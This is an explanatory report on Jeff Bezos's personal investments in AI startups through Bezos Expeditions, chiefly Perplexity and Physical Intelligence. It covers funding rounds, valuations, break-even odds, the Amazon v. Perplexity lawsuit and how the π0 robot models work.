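# Jeff Bezos's Personal Investments in AI Startups Through Bezos Expeditions

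## How Bezos Expeditions invests and what a stake can show

Jeff Bezos, the founder and executive chair of Amazon, invests his own money in artificial intelligence (AI) companies, mostly through a private firm, Bezos Expeditions. Since January 2024 he has backed Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and Physical Intelligence, which trains AI models to control robots. He also co-founded and co-leads Prometheus, a company building AI tools for engineers, and in 2026 he invested in several younger research companies around it. Some of these investments may show what Bezos expects from AI, and reporters and other investors tend to treat each one that way. But a stake that is small relative to his wealth, in a company with a small chance of a very large payoff, is consistent with many expectations, including that the company will probably fail.

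### The firm and its neighbours

Bezos Expeditions is a family office, a private firm that manages the money of one rich person or family. More than 8,000 such offices exist worldwide, according to *Family offices are booming* (Adamczyk, 2025), and their work can range from tax planning to yacht upkeep. The Bezos office manages his private equity and venture capital investments, mostly stakes in companies whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. A J.P. Morgan report that Adamczyk cites found that family offices had an average staff of 11, and that half employed five people or fewer.

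Most accounts say Bezos Expeditions was founded in 2005. Family Wealth Report's *Bezos' Family Office Loads Up On AI Startup Investments* (2026) gave its age as 21. Zonebourse's corporate database entry *Melinda Morbeck Lewison* gives 2003 for Explore Holdings LLC, which it treats as the same firm. The managing director is Melinda Lewison, a former Lehman Brothers banker and Microsoft employee, according to Simple's *Bezos Expeditions* (2022). An older version of Simple's profile dates her tenure to 2005. The firm does not publish how much money it manages.

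It is unclear how far Bezos picks the companies himself. He told CNBC (2026) on 20 May that he sells Amazon stock to pay for his rocket company Blue Origin, for Prometheus and for "investments in small companies that I'm doing", which suggests he has some part in choosing them. Three weeks later, he said that Prometheus took most of his time, with much of the rest going to Blue Origin and to AI at Amazon (PYMNTS, *Jeff Bezos’ Family Office Accelerates AI Bets*). That leaves him little time to examine other startups, so Lewison and her staff presumably do most of that work. A headline that Bezos has backed a company usually means only that his office bought shares in it.

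Press reports also don't always distinguish the office from his other holdings. Bezos makes some investments through separate legal entities, such as Explore Investments LLC, which was named in reports of his 2024 investment in the humanoid-robot maker Figure. Bezos Expeditions lists Figure among its own investments, so which entity he used matters little for judging his views. The companies he runs or owns outright are different from those he only invests in. The firm's website links to Blue Origin and the Washington Post separately from its list of investments, and Prometheus belongs with them because Bezos helps to run it. Amazon invests its shareholders' money, and Bezos owns only about 8% of it. He told CNBC that he was not involved in some of Amazon's best-known film decisions, though he also said that he spends his time there on AI. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude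 models, may therefore have his support, but it is not an investment of his own money.

### What the portfolio holds

In February 2026 the firm's website listed 31 companies under "Selected Investments", including Airbnb, Uber, Workday and Glassybaby, which makes glass candle holders. Ten are AI or robotics companies, counting only those whose main product is an AI model, a service built directly on one, or a robot. Seven of the ten work on robots: Collaborative Robotics, Field AI, Figure, Generalist AI, Physical Intelligence, RIVR and Skild AI. The others are Perplexity, Contextual AI, which builds AI systems for businesses, and Periodic Labs, which applies AI to laboratory science.

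Several of these companies build foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The most familiar kind is the language model, which is trained mainly on text and generates a chatbot's answers. Physical Intelligence and Skild AI are trying to build comparable models for robots. The large developers of general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are not on the list.

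Two companies are borderline cases. Insitro uses machine learning to look for new drugs, and Anduril makes weapons and drones that run on autonomous software. The count of ten excludes both because their eventual products are medicine and military equipment, respectively. Including them would raise the AI share from 32% to 39% of the companies. A still looser definition would add a thirteenth, Rescale, which supplies computing for engineering simulations.

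None of these percentages measures money, and the list is incomplete. It omits Profluent, which designs proteins with AI. Altss, a firm that tracks family offices, reported that Bezos Expeditions co-led Profluent's $106 million fundraising in November 2025. The list also omits Humans&, an AI startup that the office backed in January 2026, according to the January edition of Dakota's *Family Office Deal Tracker* (2026). It still includes Twitter, years after Elon Musk bought it. *Bezos Expeditions*, from the startup database Fundable, counts 80 investments.

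The office invested quickly in the first half of 2026. FINTRX, a data company, counted eight direct investments in private companies by the end of June, the most of any family office. Five of them came in June, all in AI companies: Prometheus, Flourish, Generalist, CuspAI and General Intuition. For comparison, Hillspire, the family office of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, topped CNBC's ranking for all of 2025 with 15 investments, according to Raptor Group's *Inside Wealth Family Office 15*.

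CNBC, using FINTRX data, reported that the five June deals made up a tenth of all family-office deals that month. But the June edition of FINTRX's *Family Office Investment Activity* (2026) records 126 transactions, which would make the share 4%. CNBC's figure must come from a narrower count of about 50 deals, perhaps one that excludes acquisitions. Dakota uses its own definitions and tracked 73 direct investments in June, which would put the share near 7%.

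Later counts also include deals that were not new outside investments. The July edition of FINTRX's *Family Office Investment Activity* (2026) credits Bezos Expeditions with three more deals: $10 billion for Blue Origin, $450 million for CuspAI and $300 million for Oratomic, which FINTRX files under AI. Adding them to the eight gives eleven, but only Oratomic was a new outside company. CuspAI had already appeared in June, and Blue Origin is Bezos's own company, which was then seeking outside money for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Bezos's Blue Origin takes outside money at $130bn*). Dakota's *Top Family Offices Making Direct Investments* (2026) lists ICONIQ Capital and Doerr Capital as the busiest offices in July, with three deals each. Family offices as a whole kept buying, with 342 transactions in the third quarter according to FINTRX data (Randall, 2026, *Family offices poured $68.3B into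 AI and RIA deals in Q3 2026*). Judging by July, the five deals in June look more like a burst than a steady rate.

### What a funding round does and does not disclose

A private company raises money in funding rounds. In each round it sells new shares, usually to several investors at one price. The early rounds are called seed, Series A, Series B and so on. One investor, the lead, normally negotiates the price that the others accept.

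Suppose a startup with 80 million shares raises $100 million by selling 20 million new ones at $5 each. It now has 100 million shares, so its post-money valuation is $500 million. This is the value of the whole company at the round's share price, including the money just raised. An investor who paid $25 million owns 5%. Two years later, the company sells another 25 million shares at $20, for a post-money valuation of $2.5 billion. The early investor still has 5 million shares, but they are now 4% of 125 million. This drop in percentage ownership, here by a fifth, is called dilution. The company's valuation has grown fivefold, while the value of the investor's stake has grown fourfold, from $25 million to $100 million.

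News reports give the size of a funding round and often the valuation, but rarely the amount that any one investor paid. Dakota warns that its deal values are totals for the whole round, which can be far larger than one investor's share. Stanciuc (2026), in *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation to build AI*, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock as sources of the $12 billion that Prometheus raised in June. FINTRX described Bezos's five June deals as "multiple billions deployed from a single investor", but round totals cannot support that claim.

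In the few cases where the size of Bezos's own contribution has become public, it is around $100 million, as with the AI company Flourish. Simple cites a Forbes estimate that put his net worth at about $361.3 billion in October 2026. A $100 million investment is 0.028% of that, equivalent to about $55 for a household worth $200,000. An observer can therefore infer little about how strongly Bezos believes in a company from an investment of this size, even though it would take up a large part of many venture funds.

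### The odds that justify a bet

An investor can also put money into a company while thinking it more likely than not to fail. Let M be the number of times the company's valuation multiplies if it succeeds, d the fraction of the investor's percentage lost to dilution along the way, and p the chance of success. Assume that failure returns nothing. Each dollar invested then becomes M(1 − d) dollars with probability p and zero otherwise, so the average result is pM(1 − d). The bet breaks even or better when

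p ≥ 1 / (M(1 − d)).

With M = 20 and d = 0.3, success turns $1 into $14, so the required chance of success is one in fourteen, or about 7%. An investment can be reasonable at those odds even though it will probably fail. If success multiplies the valuation by only five, with the same dilution, the required chance rises to 29%. Buying late or at a high price therefore requires more confidence. Twenty times a $500 million valuation is $10 billion, which many technology companies have reached. Twenty times Prometheus's $41 billion valuation is $820 billion, which hardly any private company has reached, although Anthropic's May 2026 funding round valued it at $965 billion.

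The formula gives the lowest chance of success that would justify an investment, but the investor may think the chance is much higher. Someone who gives a company a 7% chance and someone who gives it 70% might both buy. Holding several stakes also doesn't show that the investor expects any particular company to succeed. The Bezos Expeditions list includes about seven robotics companies. If seven companies each had a one-in-fourteen chance of success, and their outcomes were independent, all seven would fail about 60% of the time.

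The simple formula also leaves out time. Adamczyk reports that family offices target an average return of around 11% a year. Money growing at that rate would nearly triple in ten years, so an investor who wanted the same return from the startup would need a chance of success near 20%, rather than 7%. Recovering some money from failures lowers the required chance. A struggling startup may sell itself for less than its last valuation and return part of the investment, and investors usually hold preference shares, which entitle them to repayment before founders and employees receive anything. If failures returned 30 cents on the dollar on average, the 7% threshold would drop to about 5%.

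### Bezos on losing bets

Bezos talks about the AI boom in similar terms. At Italian Tech Week in October 2025, he called it "a kind of industrial bubble", as distinct from a financial one (Goldman, 2025, *Jeff Bezos is putting $6.2 billion*). He compared it to the biotechnology boom of the 1990s. Many of the companies that went public in those years went bankrupt or sold themselves for a fraction of their starting value, but the drugs they had developed remained.

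He repeated the comparison on CNBC on 20 May 2026. He said that "every experiment is getting funded" in the current phase, good ideas and bad, because investors cannot yet tell them apart. He did not say whether he counted himself among those investors. He added that the good ideas "will pay for all of the losers".

For an investor, that last remark amounts to the break-even formula. By Bezos's own account, though, many biotech shareholders lost money and the benefit went to patients. That precedent supports the claim that society can gain from a boom that ruins many of its investors, but it doesn't support his remark. Bezos also had reasons to sound relaxed about a bubble, because Prometheus was about to announce its $12 billion round and Blue Origin was considering outside investors. Even so, his own office was buying into a market in which he expects many funded companies to fail.

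### When a stake says more

Leading a round is better evidence of belief in a company than joining a round, because the lead sets the price and usually examines the company most closely, while other investors can rely on that work. Besides co-leading the Profluent round, the family office was reportedly leading the June round at CuspAI, which builds AI models for designing materials, according to Dina (2026), in *CuspAI*. The office seems to lead only occasionally, since Fundable counts 13 of its 80 investments as leads. In trackers' summaries, "led" may not mean that the office led the round. Dakota wrote that the office led January's largest family-office deal by investing in Skild AI, but it was ranking deals by size, which does not show who set the price.

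A second purchase at a higher price is also stronger evidence of an investor's confidence, because the investor has by then seen the company from the inside and the valuation has less room to multiply. In June 2026, Generalist, which builds models for robots, named Bezos Expeditions as an existing investor that had invested again. But some repeat purchases are nearly routine. Early investors often have the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep their percentage, and they may use it without reassessing the company.

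Bezos's time is scarcer than his money. He could make a hundred investments of $100 million with less than 3% of his fortune, but he couldn't help run that many companies. Goldman notes that Prometheus is the first company in which he has taken a formal operating role since he stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in July 2021. He told CNBC that he became its co-chief executive because the idea excited him so much.

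## Perplexity and AI search

Bezos has invested in Perplexity but has apparently spent little time on it. The San Francisco company, founded in August 2022, runs an AI search engine that answers questions in a few paragraphs, with links to its sources. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, is a former OpenAI researcher. When Bezos Expeditions invested, the company was 17 months old and had very little revenue.

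### The January 2024 round

Perplexity announced on 4 January 2024 that it had raised $73.6 million at a valuation of about $520 million. The venture capital firm IVP led the round. Verdict's *AI startup Perplexity raises $73.6m* lists 15 investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture firms NEA and Bessemer, Shopify's co-founder Tobi Lütke, and Bezos "through Bezos Expeditions Fund". Neither Bezos nor Perplexity has disclosed how much he invested. The investors together bought about 14% of the company, so his stake was smaller, probably much smaller.

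Investors paid a high price for such a young business. While the deal was still in progress, Clark and Palazzolo reported in *IVP Leads Investment in AI Search Startup Perplexity at $500 Million Valuation* that Perplexity had $3 million in annual recurring revenue and that the investors were paying about 150 times that. By January, Srinivas put annual revenue at $5 million to $10 million, as Mollman (2024) reported in *Jeff Bezos–backed AI search startup’s CEO*. The company reported 10 million monthly users and more than half a billion queries in 2023. It had 38 employees and was not profitable.

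Srinivas presented Perplexity as a successor to Google, which had roughly 90% of the search market. "If you can directly answer somebody's question, nobody needs those 10 blue links," he told the Wall Street Journal, referring to Google's search results. He told Reuters that people would come to see Google as "legacy and old". He also argued that Google had no incentive to move fast because it earns its money when people click on links (Mollman, *Jeff Bezos's investment in Perplexity AI has nearly doubled in value*, March 2024).

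The pitch was that people would come to prefer a written answer to a list of links, and that Google would be too slow to give them one. If people did come to prefer written answers but Google was not too slow, it could write the answers itself and keep its users.

Bezos does not appear to have explained the investment publicly. Mollman suggests that Perplexity's growing user numbers attracted him, much as the web's growth had when he founded Amazon, but does not quote him on this.

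### How Perplexity answers a question

Perplexity uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Contextual AI, also in Bezos's portfolio, sells systems of this kind. Sacra's *Perplexity*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives an example of a question suited to this method: "How do I provide a California employee with health insurance?"

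Broadly, the software turns the user's question into one or more search queries and runs them against an index, a stored catalogue of web pages. It ranks the results by how closely their wording or meaning matches the question, and may also favour recent pages or reliable sites. It then gives a language model the question and the most relevant passages from the top-ranked pages, with an instruction to answer from those passages and cite them. The model writes the answer, and its citations appear as links.

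A language model on its own can use only its training data, which ends at a certain date. Retrieval supplies newer information, and the links let readers check it. According to a later Fortune profile of the company, the method reduced invented statements and made them easier to spot but did not eliminate them. The search may return a page that is wrong or out of date, or the model may misread a good one. In either case the answer still has a citation, which can make it look more reliable than it is.

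Perplexity relies heavily on other companies' models. "We don't train the foundation models," Srinivas told Fortune (2024). Its first product passed the top results from Microsoft's Bing to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The company later adapted open models from Mistral and Meta, and its Sonar model is a modified version of Meta's Llama. But its strongest answers still come from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to Huxiu's *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026). These suppliers also compete with Perplexity and could raise their prices or restrict access.

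In January 2026, Perplexity signed a three-year, $750 million deal with Microsoft that gives it access to many of these models. The deal averages $250 million a year, more than the $232 million in annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) that Sacra estimates Perplexity had at the end of 2025.

### Later rounds and the current valuation

Perplexity's valuation rose about 38-fold in 20 months. The table combines figures from Verdict, Huxiu, Sacra and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2024), which advised Perplexity.

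| Round | Raised | Valuation | Bezos's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $73.6 million | $520 million | New investor |
| April 2024 | $62.7 million | Over $1 billion | Returning investor |
| Mid-2024 | $250 million | $3 billion | Unclear |
| December 2024 | $500 million | $9 billion | Unclear |
| July 2025 | $100 million | $18 billion | Unclear |
| September 2025 | $200 million | $20 billion | Unclear |

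Bezos's second purchase, at about twice the first price, is some evidence of confidence. But it came less than four months after the first, so he had little new information about the business. Sacra lists him among Perplexity's notable investors without saying which rounds he joined.

In August 2026, Nvidia was discussing investing in a new multibillion-dollar Perplexity round at a valuation above $30 billion, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation*. Nvidia had first considered licensing Perplexity's technology and hiring some of its staff. There is no sign that the round has closed. *Perplexity Valuation 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) found in October that most published valuations still traced back to a 2025 round, and Sacra's profile still listed a $20 billion valuation in early December.

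Even a completed deal would be uncertain evidence of Perplexity's value, because Nvidia might accept a higher price than an investor with nothing to sell. Perplexity's products increasingly need the kind of chips Nvidia sells. Huxiu reports that Perplexity plans to use Nvidia's Vera processors and has signed an agreement with CoreWeave, a cloud company that Nvidia supports.

Perplexity's revenue has grown faster than its valuation since the first Bezos investment. Sacra estimates annualized revenue of $7 million at the end of 2023 and $63 million a year later. Eastmoney's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026) reported that Srinivas said in mid-November 2026 that it had just passed $1 billion. Perplexity claims more than 100 million monthly users, but Huxiu also cites data that put the figure between 30 million and 45 million. Some of the user growth came from giveaways, including a free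 year for customers of the Indian phone company Airtel.

Srinivas has also moved up his plans for a stock market listing. In June 2026 he said Perplexity was "planning for something in 2028", regardless of what OpenAI and Anthropic did, according to Dina (2026) in *Perplexity keeps 2028 IPO plan as OpenAI and Anthropic file*. By 17 November he thought a listing was possible as early as 2027, Dobler (2026) reports in *Srinivas*. Early investors' gains will remain mostly unrealized until a listing or another sale of shares.

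### Search or agents

By 2025 Perplexity's original product had many imitators. Asplund wrote in *Perplexity at $148M/year* that every AI lab had by then turned search with citations into a commodity. The claim that people wanted written answers had held up fairly well, since so many companies found them worth offering, but rivals had not been too slow to compete, as the other claim had predicted.

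In February 2026 Perplexity launched Computer, an AI agent that carries out tasks in several steps rather than only answering questions. Computer can divide a job among up to 19 models, and can shop or send emails for its user. Subscribers to the $200-a-month plan receive monthly credits and pay for further use. Perplexity has given up on advertising, the main source of Google's search revenue. By the spring it was "betting everything on Computer", Asplund wrote in *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork*.

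Sources differ on how much Computer contributed to this year's growth. Huxiu credits it with changing the company's growth curve. An earlier version of Sacra's *Perplexity* attributed the rise to $454 million in March to Computer and its usage-based pricing, but Sacra now describes Computer as a growth driver alongside search subscriptions. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia envisage d'investir dans Perplexity* (2026), summarizing The Information's reporting, attributes growth only "in part" to Computer. None of these sources separates revenue from Computer and search subscriptions, and doing so cleanly may be impossible because the $200 plan includes both.

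Extending the previous year's trend gives a rough estimate of Computer's contribution. Sacra's estimates grew 3.7-fold during 2025, before Computer existed. At that pace, annualized revenue would have reached about $320 million by the end of March 2026 and $730 million by mid-November. The reported figures were $454 million and $1 billion. The November gap of $270 million is about a third of the year's growth. Computer may have contributed more than that, because companies rarely keep growing so fast as they get larger. But growth did not come from agents alone, since Indian subscription and in-app revenue rose about 60% between February and mid-August, as the first free Airtel subscriptions ran out.

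According to The Information, Perplexity told prospective investors in late 2024 to expect annualized revenue of $127 million in 2025 and $656 million by the end of 2026, as it tried to sell search subscriptions to millions of people. It beat the 2025 figure by more than 80% without Computer. Agents clearly produced a good part of the growth in 2026, but the evidence doesn't show that they produced most of it.

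Bezos invested in Perplexity when it promised to replace Google's results page. The company now increasingly sells automated office work, so his investment paid off partly for a different reason than the original one. Some of Perplexity's search expertise carried over, since both products depend on combining other companies' models.

### The odds in hindsight

Perplexity's valuation rose about 38-fold, from $520 million to $20 billion. The later rounds in the table would alone cause about 20% dilution, and employee shares would add to that. If total dilution since January 2024 is 30%, each dollar invested then is now worth about $27 on paper. By the break-even formula, a chance of success of about 4% would have justified the investment.

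That figure relies on hindsight, because nobody knew in January 2024 how much Perplexity would be worth if it succeeded. An investor who expected a successful Perplexity to reach $5 billion would have needed about a 15% chance of success, assuming the same dilution. The $20 billion valuation is also only as reliable as the price investors paid for 1% of the company.

Bezos's gain from Perplexity is small relative to his fortune. Even if he had supplied the entire $73.6 million raised in January 2024, his shares from that round would now be worth about $2 billion, or roughly half a percent of his estimated wealth.

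### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's move into agents also led to a lawsuit from Amazon. In July 2025 Perplexity launched Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant. If a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the assistant to buy batteries, for example, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click on a product, and the assistant carries it out in the user's browser. This repeats until the assistant finishes the task. Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's browser, never directly with Perplexity's servers.

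Amazon wants such agents to identify themselves. Before Comet's release, it told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give its assistant a distinctive user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser's software to websites. Amazon could have used that string to block the assistant. Amazon also says that Perplexity broke a 2024 agreement to pause shopping by agents and disguised Comet's assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

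After technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity replied that its assistant has the same permissions as the person using it. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to stifle rivals to its own AI tools and to "bombard" shoppers with ads.

Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. The federal law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and obtains information from it. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She considered the question close but found Amazon likely to win because a customer's permission could not replace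 Amazon's own. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

On 4 August three judges of the appeals court vacated the injunction. They reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, that the law concerns entry by a person, not by a tool, and that the person entering Amazon's computers was the customer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the judges distinguished an earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook.

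The judges also noted that the anti-hacking law carries criminal penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that courts resolve doubts about such laws in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could have exposed its own customers to prosecution. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak as well. One of its complaints was that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, called the decision "a win for user control".

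But the ruling is narrow. It is an early-stage decision about whether Amazon is likely to succeed under the two anti-hacking laws, so contract and tort claims remain possible. The judges also said that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. This could matter for Computer, which Huxiu describes as a cloud product. If Computer visits a shop from Perplexity's own servers rather than through the customer's browser, the court's main reason for siding with Perplexity would not apply.

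Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the appeal with a larger group of judges, Yona reported for FindLaw. It argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their decision "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December. The August decision sent the case back to the district court, where Amazon can continue its suit without the injunction.

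Bezos chairs Amazon's board and has backed Perplexity, but there is no public evidence that he took part in Amazon's decision to sue Perplexity, in Perplexity's defence or in any attempt to settle. He may have known about the suit in advance, since he spends time on AI at Amazon. His financial interest lies overwhelmingly with Amazon, because his 8% stake there is worth far more than any he could plausibly hold in Perplexity. His roles as Amazon's chair and as a startup investor also overlapped, without a dispute, when Amazon bought RIVR, a robotics company that his family office had backed.

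## Physical Intelligence and general-purpose robot models

Physical Intelligence, which Bezos first backed in November 2024, trains AI models that control robots and offers them to the companies that build or operate the machines. Its founders include Karol Hausman, the chief executive and a former Google DeepMind researcher, Chelsea Finn of Stanford, Sergey Levine of Berkeley, and Lachy Groom, a former executive at the payments company Stripe, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026).

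The founders' central claim is that one model can learn to control many kinds of robot. Most industrial robots run software written for one machine and one job. If they are right, a company that wants a robot to pack boxes could adapt an existing model with a modest number of examples instead of starting from scratch.

### The funding rounds

In November 2024 the company raised $400 million at a post-money valuation of about $2.4 billion. Press reports named Bezos as a lead investor, alongside the venture firms Thrive Capital and Lux Capital. Nobody has disclosed how much of the $400 million was his. With three leads, it is hard to tell who set the price, but this was still a more significant role than being one of the 15 investors on Perplexity's list. The company was then less than a year old and had published its first model the month before.

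Bezos invested again a year later. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) reported a $600 million round led by CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, with Bezos among the returning investors. The company was valued at $5 billion before the new money, so he paid roughly twice the 2024 share price. This is better evidence of confidence than his quick second purchase of Perplexity shares, because he had a year of results to judge. However, he may simply have used a right to keep his percentage.

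It is unclear whether Bezos joined Physical Intelligence's next round. In March, Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion at $11 Billion* (2026) named Peter Thiel's Founders Fund as a likely participant. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) gives the final valuation as $11.5 billion and lists Bezos among the company's backers, but does not say which rounds he joined. By late October, the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of about $20 billion. Bloomberg's sources said it had no revenue.

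If the 2026 round raised about $1 billion, a dollar invested in November 2024 was worth about $3.90 on paper afterwards, before any dilution from employee shares. At a $20 billion valuation, it would be worth between $6 and $7. New buyers need much more confidence in the company than Bezos did. If success means a $100 billion company and dilution reduces an investor's percentage stake by 30%, the chance of success needed to break even was about 3% at the 2024 price and about 8% at the November 2025 price, and would be 29% at $20 billion.

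### How π0 turns images into movement

The company's first model, π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It has two parts (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024). The larger is PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). PaliGemma had already learned from web images and text what objects such as shirts and toasters look like. The smaller part, the "action expert", has 300 million parameters and produces the motor commands.

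The model receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. It outputs 50 commands at a time. Some of the robots carry out 50 commands a second, so for them each output covers about a second of movement. Each command has 18 numbers, enough for the largest robot in the training data, which has two arms, two grippers, a moving base and an adjustable torso. For smaller robots, zeros fill the unused places, which lets one network learn from seven types of robot.

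Earlier vision-language-action models typically turned movements into discrete symbols and generated them one after another, as a chatbot generates words. That worked poorly for fast, delicate tasks such as folding cloth. Physical Intelligence's π0 instead uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and gradually refines them together into a short sequence of movements.

Training takes a recorded action A and some random noise ε, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

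x = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

At τ = 0 the mix is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded action. As τ rises, x travels in a straight line from ε to A with velocity A − ε. The network receives the mix along with the images, the instruction and the joint angles, and it learns to predict that velocity. (The paper prints the target as ε − A, but its own rule for generating actions requires A − ε.)

When the robot acts, there is no recorded action to use, so the software draws new random noise, uses the network to compute a velocity, moves a small step in that direction and repeats. For a single number with A = 2 and ε = −1, the velocity is 2 − (−1) = 3. Each step of 0.1 adds 0.3, so ten steps lead from −1 through −0.7 and −0.4 to 2. π0 also takes ten steps, but each step changes up to 900 numbers at once.

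That example has only one right answer, but a person folding a shirt might start with either sleeve. Suppose A = 2 in half the demonstrations and A = −2 in the other half. A network trained to predict the action directly by minimizing the average squared error would output 0, a movement nobody made. With flow matching, noise of −1 ends up near −2 and noise of 1 near 2, so the robot starts with one sleeve or the other.

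The company trained π0 on public datasets and about 10,000 hours of its own robot demonstrations, which covered 68 tasks. Without further training for a specific task, the model was nearly perfect at folding a T-shirt that started flat and at clearing an easy table, in ten trials of each. It outperformed two earlier models, OpenVLA and Octo, trained on the same data, even when π0 was trained for no more steps than either. Harder jobs, such as folding laundry from a crumpled pile, needed extra training on selected examples. Black and colleagues used about 5 hours of such examples for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the most complex.

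### What the later models showed

π0 had mostly worked in familiar settings. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested whether a robot could tidy homes it had never seen. They had about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from elsewhere, including other robots and the web. Given an instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink", π0.5 first writes itself a smaller task, such as "pick up the cup", and then generates the movements for it.

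In three unfamiliar homes, the robots put away dishes, laundry and other items with fairly consistent success. In a separate experiment in mock homes, performance generally improved as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one trained on the test homes themselves. This matters commercially because a household robot would be of little use if its maker had to collect data in every customer's home. The paper also reports that unfamiliar drawer handles caused trouble, that the robot's arm sometimes hid the spill it was meant to wipe, and that the robot could open and close the same drawer several times.

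Both models learned mainly by copying people, which limits how fast and reliable they can become. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had robots practise. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took over the controls to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate how many time steps remained until the task was done. If its estimate falls from 300 steps to 200 while the robot takes 50, the robot has done 50 steps better than expected. Actions are labelled positive if this gain exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise, except that human corrections are always labelled positive. The model learns from both kinds of action, and when deployed it receives the positive label as part of its instructions.

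On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. But the practice produced a separate specialized model for each task, and people still had to judge the attempts.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) put those skills back into one general model. They trained it partly on the specialists' recorded attempts, including bad ones, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality data improved the model when the data was labeled, but could make the model worse without labels. The resulting model matched the specialists, and it folded laundry and built boxes faster than they did.

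In one experiment, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are heavy industrial machines, and succeeded in 80% of attempts. The company had data from these arms doing other jobs, but all its laundry data came from other robots, mostly much lighter ones. π0.7 did best when a small world model supplied pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The robot grasped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, while the human operators of the lighter robots had often tilted the gripper.

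Ten expert operators controlling the same arms remotely succeeded 80.6% of the time. They averaged 375 hours of experience with robots but had never folded shirts with this one, so they would presumably have improved with practice. The comparison supports the founders' claim that skills can transfer between robots. It is weaker evidence that the robot is ready for work, since a laundry could hardly use a robot that fails on one shirt in five.

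Ai and colleagues report that success rates often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data but fall to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They also say it is hard to establish which tasks are truly new, because such a large dataset may contain similar movements under other labels. The company ran all these tests itself and chose the tasks and scoring.

### From research to customers

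On 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers through a test version of an API, a service that other companies' software can call. Developers upload recordings from their own robots, adapt a model on the company's computers and then run it over the internet. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes examples including a driverless wheel loader filling a dump truck in Utah and a two-armed robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly. Almond, which makes the second robot, achieved this after four days of work with the API.

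Some partners already use the models in commercial work. Weave Robotics, for example, uses them to fold laundry for businesses around San Francisco. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Weave reported that training an earlier model on data that included Weave's halved how often remote operators had to step in. Operators still step in, and the figure comes from Weave, which has an interest in the product.

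The launch post acknowledges that some early users had network problems, which matter more when a robot's model runs in a distant data centre. It also says that robotic construction, surgery or warehouse automation "each requires an entire company". This is partly a sales pitch, since those companies are the intended customers, but it also means Physical Intelligence's revenue depends on other startups completing the difficult last stage of building each application. According to Dina, the API has increased investors' interest in the new round. Two weeks after launch, the API had apparently not produced any revenue.

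### The other robotics stakes

Bezos's other robotics investments differ mainly in whether the company builds the robot. Figure builds humanoid robots, and its investors are betting that one company should design both the body and the software. Gurman and Tan (2024) reported in *Jeff Bezos and Nvidia join OpenAI and Microsoft in backing a humanoid* that Bezos committed $100 million to Figure through Explore Investments in February 2024. Figure was valued at roughly $2 billion before the round, which raised about $675 million, so he would have received nearly 4% of the company. In September 2025, Figure announced a $39 billion valuation. Even if later rounds diluted his stake by 25%, it would be worth about $1.1 billion at that price.

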